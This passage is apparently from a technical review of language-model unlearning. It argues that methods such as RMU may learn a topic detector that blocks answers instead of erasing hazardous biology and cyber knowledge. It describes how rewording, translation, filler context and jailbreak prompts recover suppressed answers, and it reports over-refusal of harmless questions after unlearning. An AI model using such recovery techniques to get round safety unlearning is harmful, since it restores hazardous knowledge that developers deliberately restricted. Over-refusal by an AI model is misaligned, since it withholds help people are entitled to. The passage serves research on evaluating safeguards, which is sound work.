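The noise is small, follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with an average of zero, and is equally strong in every direction. The number η sets its strength. Treating the model as approximately linear for small changes, Dang and colleagues derive the change in the output, Δ:

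Δ ~ N(0, ηJᵀJ)

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the internal state. The output shifts at random, and it shifts more when the noise is stronger or the model is more sensitive. A larger shift makes a wrong answer more likely. The theorem also suggests that pushing harder during unlearning should make a model more fragile, which fits the measured results for RMU and its variants.

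The evidence for the assumption is weak. Dang and colleagues measured how the internal state at layer 7 changed on the altered MMLU questions and plotted the changes along the two directions in which they varied most. The points formed a roughly Gaussian cloud centred near zero. But the internal state has thousands of dimensions, so a plot of two can't show whether the noise is equally strong in the others.

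The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the backdoor reading. If RMU teaches the model to link forget-tokens to one fixed direction, a forget-token should push the state consistently that way, and the average change should not be zero. Dang and colleagues state the assumption for unlearned models, but nothing in the noise formula depends on unlearning. Any inserted word changes the internal state of any model, so the theorem describes the effects of a disturbance but does not show that unlearning causes one. The evidence that it does is that unlearned models lose accuracy and the original model does not.

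### Adding noise during training

During unlearning, the training target for each retain-set text is what the original model produces. The proposed remedy, Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), adds a little random noise to the original model's internal state at one layer before computing that target. The unlearned model thus learns to behave normally on harmless text even when its internal state varies somewhat, which should make a forget-token in a harmless question less disruptive.

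A second theorem estimates the chance that the model's error does not grow when a forget-token appears:

P ≈ 1/2 − (1/π) × arctan[√(η/ν) ÷ (1 + g′/g)]

Here ν is the strength of the added noise, and g and g′ measure how steeply the error changes with the internal state, without and with the token. If the token's disturbance and the added noise are equally strong and g′ equals g, P is about 35%. Quadrupling ν raises it to about 42%. P cannot exceed 50%, so the guarantee is modest. The derivation also assumes the finished model's internal state is noisy when it answers, although the method adds noise only during training.

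RNA raised accuracy substantially for some methods and not at all for others. The table shows Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU before and after RNA when one of the wrong options is the virus's name or a phrase from the forget set.

| Method | Virus's name | Two-token phrase | Sixteen-token phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 47.3% → 52.3% | 52.7% → 52.1% | 41.8% → 41.4% |
| RSV | 48.8% → 56.4% | 53.0% → 56.4% | 43.7% → 44.2% |
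| NPO, KL | 29.4% → 48.0% | 25.2% → 48.1% | 31.2% → 38.2% |
| NPO, MSE | 43.2% → 46.3% | 44.3% → 47.7% | 36.3% → 36.7% |
| DPO, MSE | 24.9% → 56.0% | 27.4% → 52.0% | 32.6% → 52.2% |
| SimNPO, MSE | 31.2% → 52.5% | 29.4% → 54.8% | 33.2% → 44.4% |

DPO with MSE rose from chance accuracy to nearly normal. RMU gained five points when the wrong option was the virus's name but did not improve when it was a phrase. Longer phrases harmed RMU more than shorter ones, as expected if each additional token on the topic adds to the disturbance. The published results for adaptive RMU on longer phrases are unusable, because the scores after RNA at eight and sixteen tokens repeat those at two and four and don't match the gains printed beside them.

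Dang and colleagues searched for the best noise level for each method and, in the phrase tests, for each phrase length, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. They also compared RNA with weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of preventing overfitting, which often failed to help. For SimNPO with KL, though, weight decay (45.4%) did better than RNA (41.9%).

RNA left ordinary MMLU scores almost unchanged but slightly weakened the forgetting. WMDP scores rose by up to about three points on Zephyr in the main test, and from 27.9% to 33.2% on Llama with NPO. Models trained with RNA also relearned the forgotten material faster from a few forget-set samples, and generally recovered more of it after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text. Dang and colleagues say that RNA does not erase knowledge either. It makes the model less likely to confuse a harmless question with a forbidden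 one, but the forgetting mechanism stays the same.

### Harmless questions close to the topic

Users rarely see a virus's name among the answer choices for a history question, but someone studying ordinary microbiology will use many of the same terms as the forget set. Diamant and colleagues tested this case in WMDP++, an August 2026 extension of WMDP. Besides the harsher prompts, it contains 100 biology and 100 cybersecurity boundary questions, which are harmless but close to the unlearned material. For a model that has unlearned beekeeping, for example, a boundary question might ask how wasps build their nests.

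In the biology results below, "Hardest prompts" is the highest WMDP score across the attack prompts, and "School biology" covers MMLU's high-school and college biology questions.

| Model and method | WMDP | Hardest prompts | MMLU | School biology | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 74.7% | 100% |
| Llama, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 37.9% | 26% |
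| Llama, ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 66.3% | 48% |
| Llama, NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 54.2% | 36% |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 41.9% | 29% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9% | – | 58.7% | 72.0% | 98% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 69.2% | 47% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 54.1% | 52.8% | 46.3% | 28% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 42.3% | 37.4% | 26% |

On Llama, RMU resisted the hardest prompts but also damaged harmless knowledge. Accuracy on boundary questions, which cover harmless microbiology, fell from 100% to 26%, close to chance. MMLU accuracy also fell by 20 points. Part of RMU's robustness may therefore come from general damage to the model.

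The comparison is cleaner for Zephyr, where RMU lowered the MMLU score by one point and the school biology score by three, yet boundary accuracy fell from 98% to 47%. After correction for guessing, the model kept about 30% of its knowledge on boundary questions and about 28% on the forgotten questions under the hardest prompts. By that measure, RMU preserved harmless related material hardly better than the material it was supposed to remove.

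Heavy losses on boundary questions did not guarantee robustness. SimNPO on Llama lost almost as much as RMU on these questions, yet still produced most of the forgotten answers under the hardest prompts. Nearly every method here had such losses, but RMU also resisted the prompts. A broad detector would produce this combination, because it would react to anything near the topic, including both reworded questions and harmless ones.

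Diamant and colleagues also put solved questions on the forgotten topic before each boundary question. The original Zephyr still scored 99%, but RMU fell from 47% to 26% and SimNPO from 67% to 25%. The boundary questions had not changed, so the added text on the topic must have caused the drop. This resembles the conversations in which five biology questions worsened an RMU model's answers on every subject.

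On Zephyr, ELM's accuracy on boundary questions rose from 28% to 77% when the prompt first included solved questions on the forgotten topic, and to 93% when it first included other boundary questions. ELM had therefore blocked access to the neighbouring knowledge without removing it. The same context did not help ELM on Llama.

### How much can 100 model-written questions show?

With 100 questions, the margin of error around a score of 47% is about ten points either way. The fall from 100% to 26% is much larger than that, but the gap between RMU (26%) and SimNPO (29%) on Llama is too small to rank the two methods.

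The origin of the questions is a bigger concern. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, sorted the WMDP questions into 25 categories and wrote four harmless questions for each. A human expert checked the cybersecurity set, but only language models, including GPT-5.2 itself, checked the biology set. Diamant and colleagues explain that a proper check in biology would have taken too much of highly specialised experts' time. The pattern does hold in the cybersecurity set. With RMU, Zephyr's score fell from 96% to 46% on the cybersecurity boundary questions, but only from 56.5% to 52.0% on the related MMLU questions.

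The original models' scores are also suspicious. Llama-3-8B got 69% on WMDP and 75% on school biology, but 100% on questions meant to require professional expertise. These questions may be easier than they look. When a language model writes a multiple-choice question, the right option can be longer or more carefully worded than the others, so a model could pick it without knowing the subject.

If the correct option can be picked out because it sounds careful, the set is a poor measure of expert knowledge, but a low score on it is stronger evidence that unlearning disrupted the model. A model never exposed to the topic could also pick the careful-sounding option and would score well above 25%, so an unlearned model that scores 26% is doing worse than real ignorance would. Testing a small model that knows little biology, or giving a model only the answer options, would show how much of the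 100% score comes from such hints.

However, some boundary questions may depend on facts the model was supposed to lose. Someone who had truly forgotten beekeeping would probably also do worse on questions about wasps, even without a detector. The virus test differs mainly in that its question requires no knowledge of the forgotten topic. A drop on boundary questions can therefore reflect both false alarms and real loss of knowledge.

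RNA's results on Llama suggest that false alarms, or at least avoidable damage, account for much of the drop. On MMLU's college biology questions, which are closely related to the forget set but were not written to test unlearning, Llama scored 34.7% with plain RMU and 60.4% with RNA added. Adding RNA raised its WMDP score by only about three points. If most of the lost accuracy in college biology had depended on the forgotten facts, recovering so much of it should have raised the WMDP score far more.

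## How could training produce a topic detector instead of forgetting?

Most unlearning methods train a model to behave one way on the forget set and another way on the retain set. A model can do this without losing any facts, by learning to tell the two kinds of text apart and disrupting its processing of the forget text. The argument is even stronger for RMU, because a model that had lost the facts would do badly on the training objective.

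### RMU's two-part loss

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. RMU's loss has one part for each set of texts. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, a theoretical analysis by some of the researchers who later studied forget-tokens, write it as

L = E_F ‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α · E_R ‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

- x_F is a text from the forget set and x_R a text from the retain set. E_F and E_R are averages over those sets.
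- h(x) is the internal state of the model in training at one chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of the text. It is a list of several thousand numbers.
- h₀(x) is the state of a frozen copy of the original model at the same layer.
- u is a random direction, fixed before training starts, and c sets how far along it the target lies.
- α sets how much the retain part counts.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two states.

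The first part shrinks as the state on forget-set text approaches the target c·u, and the second part grows as the state on retain-set text moves away from the original.

Suppose a function d(x) equals 1 for every text in the forget set and 0 for every text in the retain set. A model could then compute

h(x) = h₀(x) + d(x) · (c·u − h₀(x))

This gives exactly c·u on forget-set text and the original state on retain-set text, so both parts of the loss are zero, the lowest possible value. The function d is a topic detector, and the formula gives zero loss for any d that separates the two sets, whatever feature of the text it uses.

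### The loss on beekeeping

To compare other outcomes, suppose the developer unlearns beekeeping in a model whose internal state has only two numbers. The state is (3, 1) on beekeeping manuals and (1, 2) on encyclopedia articles about other subjects. The target c·u is (6, 8), and α is 1.

| Result of training | State on bee manuals | State on other articles | Forget part | Retain part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
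| Nothing changes | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 58 | 0 | 58 |
| The model loses its bee facts and reads the manuals as ordinary text | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| All text moves to the target | (6, 8) | (6, 8) | 0 | 61 | 61 |
| All text moves halfway | (4.5, 4.5) | (3.5, 5) | 14.5 | 15.25 | 29.75 |
| Only bee text moves to the target | (6, 8) | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, and a different state in the second row could put its loss a little below 58. But a model with no knowledge of bees has no reason to match a random direction that the developer picked in advance, so the forget part of its loss stays large. Moving all text by the same amount can't bring the loss much below the fourth row's, because lowering the loss on the manuals raises it on the other articles. Only a model that treats the two kinds of text differently can bring the loss close to zero.

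Training produces such a model gradually. Training on a batch of bee manuals changes the weights so that patterns in the manuals push the model's state towards the target. The manuals contain "brood" and "super", but also "the", "day" and "after". Training on a batch of encyclopedia text then reverses the change for the common words, because the model's state on that text should stay the same. After many rounds, only patterns that are frequent in the manuals and rare in the encyclopedia still push the state towards the target.

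None of these steps changes the knowledge in the later layers, because the loss measures the state at one layer and produces no training signal for the weights above it. On Zephyr, RMU steers layer 7 of 32, and Li and colleagues changed the weights of only three layers, so facts stored in the other layers are unchanged. Training may damage some facts in the three altered layers, but the loss doesn't require it.

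Unlike RMU's loss, the losses for gradient ascent, NPO and ELM depend on the words the model predicts, so the training signal reaches every layer the developer allows to change. ELM's loss targets a novice's predictions. A model that had lost its bee facts would do fairly well on it, but so would a model that kept the facts and wrote like a novice whenever it detected bees. We can't tell from the loss alone which of the two training will produce.

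### Why the replies turn to nonsense

Dang and colleagues' analysis also explains what happens after the detector fires. They assume that RMU has worked well enough to bring the state for every token of a forget-set text close to the target:

h = c·u + ε

The small error ε differs from text to text, and the analysis treats it as random noise, as the later theorem about forget-tokens does. The later layers, written g, process this state, and a final matrix W turns the result into a score for each possible next word. For small errors, the scores are approximately

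W·g(c·u) + W·J·ε

where J is the Jacobian of those layers. Dang and colleagues concentrate on the noisy second term. They argue that it makes the scores more random, which lowers the model's confidence and leads to wrong or nonsensical replies.

The first term matters just as much, because it is the same for every question on the forgotten topic. The later layers receive almost the same state whether the question is about brood or about honey, so although they may hold the answer, they have little information about which question was asked. The model would then be right no more often than if it guessed, as with Zephyr's garbled replies. It would also give the same answer to many questions, as the RMU version of Llama seemed to do on MMLU after earlier turns on the forgotten topic.

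The derivation is a simplification. Its assumption covers every token, while the loss, as Dang and colleagues write it, constrains only the average state over a text. They also note that the later layers are too non-linear for a complete analysis. But the account fits the later paper's experiment, in which removing one direction from each layer brought the answers back, as expected if RMU mostly shifts the state.

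The same paper explains why the disruption tends to be in the early layers. In the three original models tested, disturbing an early layer affected the following layers more than disturbing a later one. RMU also stops working well when the internal state is longer than c, as happens in the middle and later layers, and the paper proposes Adaptive RMU to fix this. Dang and colleagues also argue that the scrambled state gives automatic prompt optimisation no useful feedback, so a model could resist such prompts while still holding the knowledge.

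### Which features separate the two sets?

The loss does not determine which feature the model uses as its detector. In the bee example, the model could use single words such as "brood", the step-by-step style of a manual, or a general representation of beekeeping that it had formed before unlearning. All three separate the manuals from the encyclopedia and give the same loss.

Detectors for subject, words and style give very different results on new prompts. A subject detector would catch the plain-language question about bees that a word detector would miss. A style detector might catch no questions, since a quiz question isn't written like a manual.

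The retain set limits which features the model can use to detect the topic. For WMDP biology, it was general Wikipedia text, so training did little to make the model distinguish hazardous microbiology from ordinary microbiology. The heavy losses on harmless boundary questions are therefore unsurprising. In the bee example, adding articles about wasps and jam to the retain set would force the model to use a narrower feature.

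Neither style nor technical words can fully explain what triggers RMU's block on WMDP. The forget set consisted of research papers, yet WMDP's short multiple-choice questions trigger the block and multiple-choice questions about history don't. Technical words play some part, since a single virus name in a harmless question lowers accuracy, but removing them from the WMDP questions hardly changed the scores.

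Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, looked for these features by measuring how much each word in a prompt contributes to the reply. They removed one token at a time and recorded how the probability of the reply changed:

C(x_i, y) = LP(x, y) − LP(x without x_i, y)

Here x is the prompt, x_i is one of its tokens, y is the model's reply, and LP is the average log probability of the reply's tokens. A positive value means the token made the reply more likely. The tokens with the largest positive values are the key tokens. The tokens "days" and "worker" would probably be among them if the original model answers the bee question with "21".

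The researchers compared the key tokens before and after unlearning and counted how often the two sets were similar, which they call keeping the correct focus. They tested six methods, including RMU and versions of gradient ascent and NPO, on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. The test material was recent BBC news, the Harry Potter books and WMDP biology.

| | News | Books | WMDP biology |
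|---|---|---|---|
| Focus kept when the answer was still right, six methods | 69.6% | 49.6% | 24.3% |
| Focus kept when the answer was lost, six methods | 35.4% | 28.2% | 18.0% |
| Focus kept when the answer was still right, RMU | 66.7% | 41.7% | 28.9% |
| Focus kept when the answer was lost, RMU | 56.9% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Lost answers recovered by stressing key words, six methods | 51.2% | 30.7% | 54.4% |
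| Lost answers recovered by stressing key words, RMU | 9.5% | 14.3% | 63.4% |

On news questions, the model tended to lose the focus when it lost the answer. On WMDP the gap is only about six points, and the focus usually changed even when the model still answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format, which limits the possible replies and makes the model depend less on words related to the knowledge. The study is therefore least informative about WMDP, the benchmark behind most of the evidence on RMU.

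A shift in focus is weak evidence for a detector. A model that had forgotten how long a worker bee takes to develop would also stop relying on the word "worker", because the word would no longer lead it to a number. After unlearning, the researchers also calculated the key tokens for the new, wrong answer, and different answers often depend on different words even in a model that has unlearned nothing. The key tokens also leave out words that push the model away from an answer, which is what a trigger would do.

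The recovery test is more informative. Zhang and colleagues added a short instruction to focus on the original model's key tokens, together with question words such as "how". This recovered about half of the lost answers on news and almost a third on Harry Potter. The added words were already in the question, so they could not give away the answer. If "brood" triggered a block, repeating it should make the model less likely to answer, so these recoveries suggest that something other than a keyword trigger causes the lost answers in those methods.

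With RMU, the result depends on the question format. The procedure recovered 10% of the answers on news and 14% on books, where the model has to write the answer, but 63% on WMDP, where it picks one of four. The procedure tries one group of key words after another, and if one correct answer is enough to count as a recovery, three or four independent random guesses would recover 58–68% of the answers. Guessing could also explain the 54% average on WMDP.

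Zhang and colleagues also offer an explanation for general damage. Gradient ascent penalises every token of a forget-set text, including words such as "when" and "did" that the model needs everywhere. In their account, training on the retain set has to restore these common words, and the model breaks down on all subjects when it fails to. This fits the observation that in models that had collapsed into nonsense, no token in the prompt had much influence on the reply.

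### A small network that hides a feature

In a language model, nobody can point to the place where a fact is stored and check whether training removed it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, used a network small enough to do so. Its input is a list of 16 features, each present 10% of the time. An encoder compresses the list into four numbers, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the original 16 from them:

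h = E·x, x̂ = ReLU(U·h + b)

E and U are weight matrices, and b is a list of 16 biases, one for each output. ReLU turns any negative number into zero, so an output is zero unless its score exceeds a threshold that the bias sets.

Samanta and colleagues first trained the network to reconstruct all 16 features. They then added a penalty on the output for feature B while the network kept reconstructing the other 15. To measure whether the network could still detect B, they used a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

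When the researchers kept the encoder fixed, the penalty lowered the output's detection score from 0.853 to 0.504. Restoring one number, B's old bias, raised it to 0.820. The decoder had kept a useful score for B but pushed it below the threshold. The recovery was only partial. In a larger set of 100 networks, the restored output caught about 36% of the inputs with B at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

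A second repair shows how a larger output can be mistaken for recovery. Replacing the negative scores with their absolute values made B's output much larger, but the output now responded more strongly to inputs without B, and its detection score fell to 0.159. The equivalent in a language model is replies that change from garbled text back to answer letters without becoming more accurate.

When the encoder could change too, most of the hidden signal disappeared. The table shows, for 30 networks, how well two kinds of probe could find B in the four compressed numbers.

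| Training | Strength of B in the encoder | Simple probe | Flexible probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress B, encoder fixed | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Suppress B, encoder trained at the same rate | 0.0023 | 0.511 | 0.722 |
| Suppress B with the encoder fixed, then train only the other 15 outputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| The same, with B absent from the inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |

In the third row, the later training applied no penalty to B. B faded because it shared space with the other features and disturbed their reconstruction. Samanta and colleagues prove a version of this under simplifying assumptions. If B is independent of the other features, it adds a term to their loss that grows with the square of B's strength, so training on those features shrinks B. In the fourth row, B never appeared in the inputs, so it didn't disturb the other features and its strength stayed the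 same.

This suggests a way training on the retain set could remove knowledge, and why it often may not. RMU's retain set rarely covers the forgotten topic. If language models behaved like the toy network, this would match the fourth row, where nothing gradually removes the knowledge. A retain set that kept activating the forgotten knowledge where it hurt performance might erase more of it.

That is only a hypothesis, and Samanta and colleagues state that their study does not establish how unlearning works in language models. Facts about bees are related to facts about flowers, and training on one of two related features can preserve the other. The network also had one known feature to suppress, and the penalty taught it to silence an output, not to recognise a topic.

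The activation function also matters. When the researchers replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother function common in language models, suppression made B's output about 20 times smaller but left its detection score at 0.851. GELU has no threshold below which the output is always zero, so comparing outputs instead of looking at their size could still reveal the signal. Forced-choice scoring similarly compares the model's outputs for the answer letters. With a trainable layer between encoder and decoder, restoring the bias raised the detection score only from 0.509 to 0.538. Whether one small repair brings a feature back therefore depends on which parts of the network were free to change.

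### Detectors built on purpose

Some recent methods explicitly build in a detector. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged. For each subject to forget, the method passes the forget set through the model once and selects the neurons in the last four layers whose activity varies most from text to text. It then attaches a small network, called a router, to each of those layers. For every token, the router takes the model's internal state as input and gives each selected neuron a gate value w between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the neuron's activity by w, so a value near 0 switches the neuron off.

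The routers train on a loss that refers only to the gates:

L = w_F + λ · (w_R − 1)²

Here w_F is the average gate value on forget-set text and w_R is the average on retain-set text, both taken across the layers with routers. Training pushes w_F towards 0 and w_R towards 1, and λ sets the weight of the retain set.

This loss makes explicit what RMU's leaves implicit. If a router can't tell the two sets apart, it has to give both the same value, and the best it can do is

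w = 1 − 1/(2λ)

which is 0.5 when λ is 1. On TOFU, the measured averages were 0.01–0.06 on forget-set text and 0.79–0.85 on retain-set text. The routers had learned to distinguish the two, and anyone with access to the model can read off how well. With RMU, a researcher has to infer the same thing from wrong answers.

The selected neurons also lose 15–21% of their activity on retain-set text, where it should not change. A tester could read the gates to see directly whether the detector missed a plain-language question about bees or fired by mistake on the sum about jars of honey.

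Prenkaj et al. report that, on TOFU, a statistical test found no difference between their model and one trained without the fictional authors to be forgotten. On a benchmark of real people, the overlap between Phi-3-mini's replies and the forgotten facts fell from 0.532 to about 0.05, even under prompts designed to get around the forgetting. The best rival method scored 0.250 on those prompts. Prenkaj and colleagues conclude that the knowledge "is gone, not merely harder to reach".

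The design contradicts that conclusion, because the original weights are all still in place and removing the routers would restore the original model exactly. The results do show that a model can pass a test comparing it with a never-exposed model, and withstand difficult rewordings, without erasing anything, using a detector about 0.01% of its size.

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, start with a detector they can inspect and then train its effect into the model. To forget a person, they collect the model's internal activity on prompts about that person and on prompts about others. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, the person's activation signature. A gate then measures how far each internal state points along the signature. Its strength is

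a = α · σ(k(z − τ))

where z is the standardised size of the state along the signature, τ is the threshold, k sets how sharply the gate opens, σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α, which starts at −1, sets the maximum effect. When z passes the threshold, the gate suppresses the part of the state that lies along the signature and leaves the rest alone.

Whenever a gate fires, the system records the prompt, the suppressed reply produced with the gate on, and the original model's factual reply. It then trains a low-rank adapter to prefer the suppressed reply, with further penalties on the factual reply and on the person's name. The developer can remove the gates after training, which leaves no gate to inspect in the finished model.

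This detector works without the person's name. Mahmood and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with nicknames, descriptions, relationships and other languages, and the share of prompts that recovered information about the forgotten people fell from 64% to 20%. Recovery fell from 79% to 16% when the prompt gave clues about relationships, but only from 84% to 33% when it was in another language. It was still 34% when the prompt pressed the model with instructions.

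Mahmood and colleagues make a more modest claim than Prenkaj and colleagues, describing their results as evidence of weaker internal activity and "not as a formal guarantee of irreversible deletion". Their measurements support this caution. On a smaller Llama model, the person's name never appeared in replies, but words associated with that person were about three times as probable as before unlearning. The detector also suppressed some related musicians whom the model was supposed to remember, even though they had included prompts about other people when they worked out the signature, which should make the detector narrower.

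### Forgetting that spreads to unseen questions

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain the success of unlearning without assuming that the model has a detector for questions. They used unlearning to stop instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B from answering harmful requests. They trained the models on 100 requests and tested them on 100 others, and the training included none of the usual jailbreaks.

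The table shows how often the models gave harmful replies to the 100 unseen requests in two tests. In the first, the researchers wrapped each request in one of ten handwritten prompts meant to get past a refusal. In the second, they wrote the first words of a compliant reply and let the model continue.

| Method | Mistral, handwritten prompts | Mistral, reply already begun | Llama, handwritten prompts | Llama, reply already begun |
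|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.2% | 92.0% | 67.8% | 87.0% |
| Refusal training | 27.3% | 85.0% | 54.3% | 88.0% |
| RMU | 14.6% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 7.4% | 0% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Safe Unlearning | 1.7% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |

Circuit Breaker trains a model so that its internal state on harmful replies points away from its original direction, and Safe Unlearning combines NPO with refusals and retain-set training. Zhang and colleagues call the spread of unlearning to unseen requests a ripple effect. They argue that refusal training teaches a model to recognise harmful questions, but disguising a question greatly changes the internal state it produces, while the harmful reply hardly changes. In the original Llama model, replies to very different harmful requests formed a cluster separate from harmless replies, and they often shared steps and stock phrases. Training against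 100 of them therefore affected the others.

This is a good reason to doubt that unlearned models only recognise the wording of questions. A method that acts on the reply should keep working after any rewording that leaves the reply the same. Acting on the reply could also explain why so few examples can be enough, as they were for DUET. It can't explain the WMDP scores, because the reply in that test is a single letter, so the prompt must trigger the block.

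The paper's measurements fit a detector for harmful replies at least as well as they fit its own explanation of the ripple effect, that the model has lost harmful knowledge. The 100 training replies did not contain the facts needed for the 100 unseen requests, so training could not target those facts. It could teach the model to disrupt any reply in the harmful cluster. In one unseen harmful request, the probability of an ordinary opening such as "Here are some" fell from 0.23 to almost zero, while in a harmless business question it stayed at 0.93. The model could still begin a list but had learned not to in one kind of context.

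The models also kept related harmless knowledge. After Safe Unlearning, Llama gave useful answers to 97 of 100 harmless questions that drew on knowledge related to the blocked replies, and Mistral to 99. But Llama refused 30% of other harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous, up from 4% before Safe Unlearning. After RMU, it refused 12%.

The ripple effect had limits. Requests to argue for a false or hateful claim succeeded more often, apparently because such texts can be written in so many ways that the replies have little in common. The method also worked less well when the harm was implicit or depended on who was asking and why. In those cases, the replies may share no feature that training could pick up.

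## What does a recovered answer prove, and what does its absence prove?

A recovered answer shows that the knowledge is still in the weights only if a model that never had it would fail the same prompt. Repeated failure shows less, because a model can fail every prompt a tester tries and still have the knowledge.

### Three premises and a conclusion

The argument from a recovered answer runs as follows:

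1. The model answers correctly once only surface cues have changed.
2. The changed prompt adds no information about the answer.
3. The gain does not come from the scoring.
4. Therefore, the knowledge is still in the weights.

In the beekeeping example, if the plain question contains no hint and the answer of 21 days is neither a lucky guess nor a side effect of the model writing letters again, the number must have come from the weights.

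Some recovered answers don't show that a model kept the knowledge, because the test changed more than a surface cue. When Pan and Wang barred a model from repeating its wrong first letter, they also removed a wrong option. Turning an open question into multiple choice puts the right answer in the prompt. Other apparent recoveries result from how the answers were scored, as did most of RMU's apparent gains from translation.

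Even a sound argument doesn't show where the knowledge came from. A model could lose everything it learned from beekeeping manuals and still know from a children's encyclopedia that a worker takes three weeks to develop. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, tested a related point outside language models. They trained 502 models, leaving out single examples so that they knew what each model had never seen. Many of these omissions didn't show in the models' predictions. A correct answer can therefore survive the complete removal of one source, although a developer who wants the fact itself gone would still count that answer as a failure.

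### Hints in the rewritten question

Researchers often ask a language model to rewrite test questions, and a model that can answer a question may include part of the answer in its rewrite. A plain version of the bee question might explain that an ordinary female takes longer to develop than a queen (16 days) but less time than a male (24 days). If only one of the four options lies between 16 and 24, a model with no knowledge of bees can now choose the right answer.

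*SAUL* (2026), a paper on an unlearning method, tries to prevent this with rules for the rewriter. The new question must keep the same meaning, answer and question type, without adding or removing information. The rules also forbid swapping a concept such as genre or nationality for a related one. They lower the risk, but a rewriter may not follow them.

*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports that native speakers checked its translations, reading 100 items per language from each of two datasets, and found the meaning accurate. This kind of check catches mistranslations but is less likely to catch hints, because a reader who already knows the right answer may not notice that the new wording points to it. Giving both the original and rewritten questions to a model never exposed to the topic is a more direct check. If that model also scores higher on the rewritten version, the rewriting has added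 information or made the question easier to guess.

### Right answers without the question

Multiple-choice questions can give the answer away even when they haven't been reworded. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* points out that researchers have mostly used such questions to test whether unlearning removed a capability.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, measured how often WMDP biology questions can be answered correctly from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. Three large models that were given the four options without the question scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before WMDP was released, so it had probably not seen the test.

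All three models answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. Random guessing would produce about 20 such questions, so nearly all of the 405 must contain some clue that helps a model choose. Using that clue can require knowledge of the subject. If only one option is a true statement about viruses, a model that knows virology can pick it without reading the question. O'Brien and colleagues class all 405 as open to shortcuts and remove them, probably discarding some questions that do test knowledge.

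These figures weaken one of the checks Doshi and Stickland used to support their recoveries. The check was a statistical test to confirm that the unlearned models' answers were not random, but a model can do much better than random guessing on WMDP biology by choosing the longest option.

### Models that never learned the subject

To measure how models score when they have never learned a subject, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove it. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. To build the filters, a language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, and a second pass kept only the 6,178 terms relevant to biological risk. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of a smaller final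 batch. The weak filter did the same for the main data, but in the final batch a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored many of them. A baseline model was trained on the same number of tokens without filtering.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 shortcut questions | The other 868 | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
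| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

For the last column, the researchers scored each option separately, so the model could not compare them, and took the most probable one. This worked for 1,076 of the questions.

The filtered models scored about 40% on the whole test and about 34% without the shortcut questions. When the options weren't shown side by side, they scored close to chance. So much of their lead over the 25% expected from guessing probably comes from comparing options, with some help from general biology knowledge. The filter may also have missed a few documents, though it caught 98% of the relevant papers in a separate test.

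O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models were simply unused to the multiple-choice format, since the filter might have removed many exam-style texts. They trained the baseline and the weak-filter model further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, filtered with the same list of terms. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap stayed the same.

How much a right answer proves depends on how often a model without the knowledge would also give it:

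weight of a right answer = P(right, knowledge kept) ÷ P(right, never learned)

For one WMDP biology question, the ratio for these models is 0.528 ÷ 0.399, or about 1.3, so a single right answer provides almost no evidence. Only a gain over hundreds of questions, measured from the level of models never exposed to the topic, provides much evidence.

### The earlier recoveries against a 40% baseline

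The earlier sections' figures for the share of knowledge left are based on an ignorant model scoring 25%. Using 40% instead changes the WMDP biology results considerably. The original models' scores below are the same as before.

| Recovery | Score before and after | Share left, 25% baseline | Share left, 40% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with LLMU, Hindi translation | 26.7% → 43.2% | 39% | 10% |
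| Llama with gradient ascent, asked to reconsider | 25.0% → 41.5% | 41% | 6% |
| Llama with NPO and retain-set training, asked to reconsider | 25.4% → 52.8% | 69% | 50% |
| Zephyr with ELM, English filler | 30.2% → 39.8% | 36% | 0% |
| Zephyr with ELM, Hindi filler | 30.2% → 57.1% | 77% | 65% |

A model that has forgotten the subject and regained only the ability to weigh up the options could produce all but the two largest recoveries.

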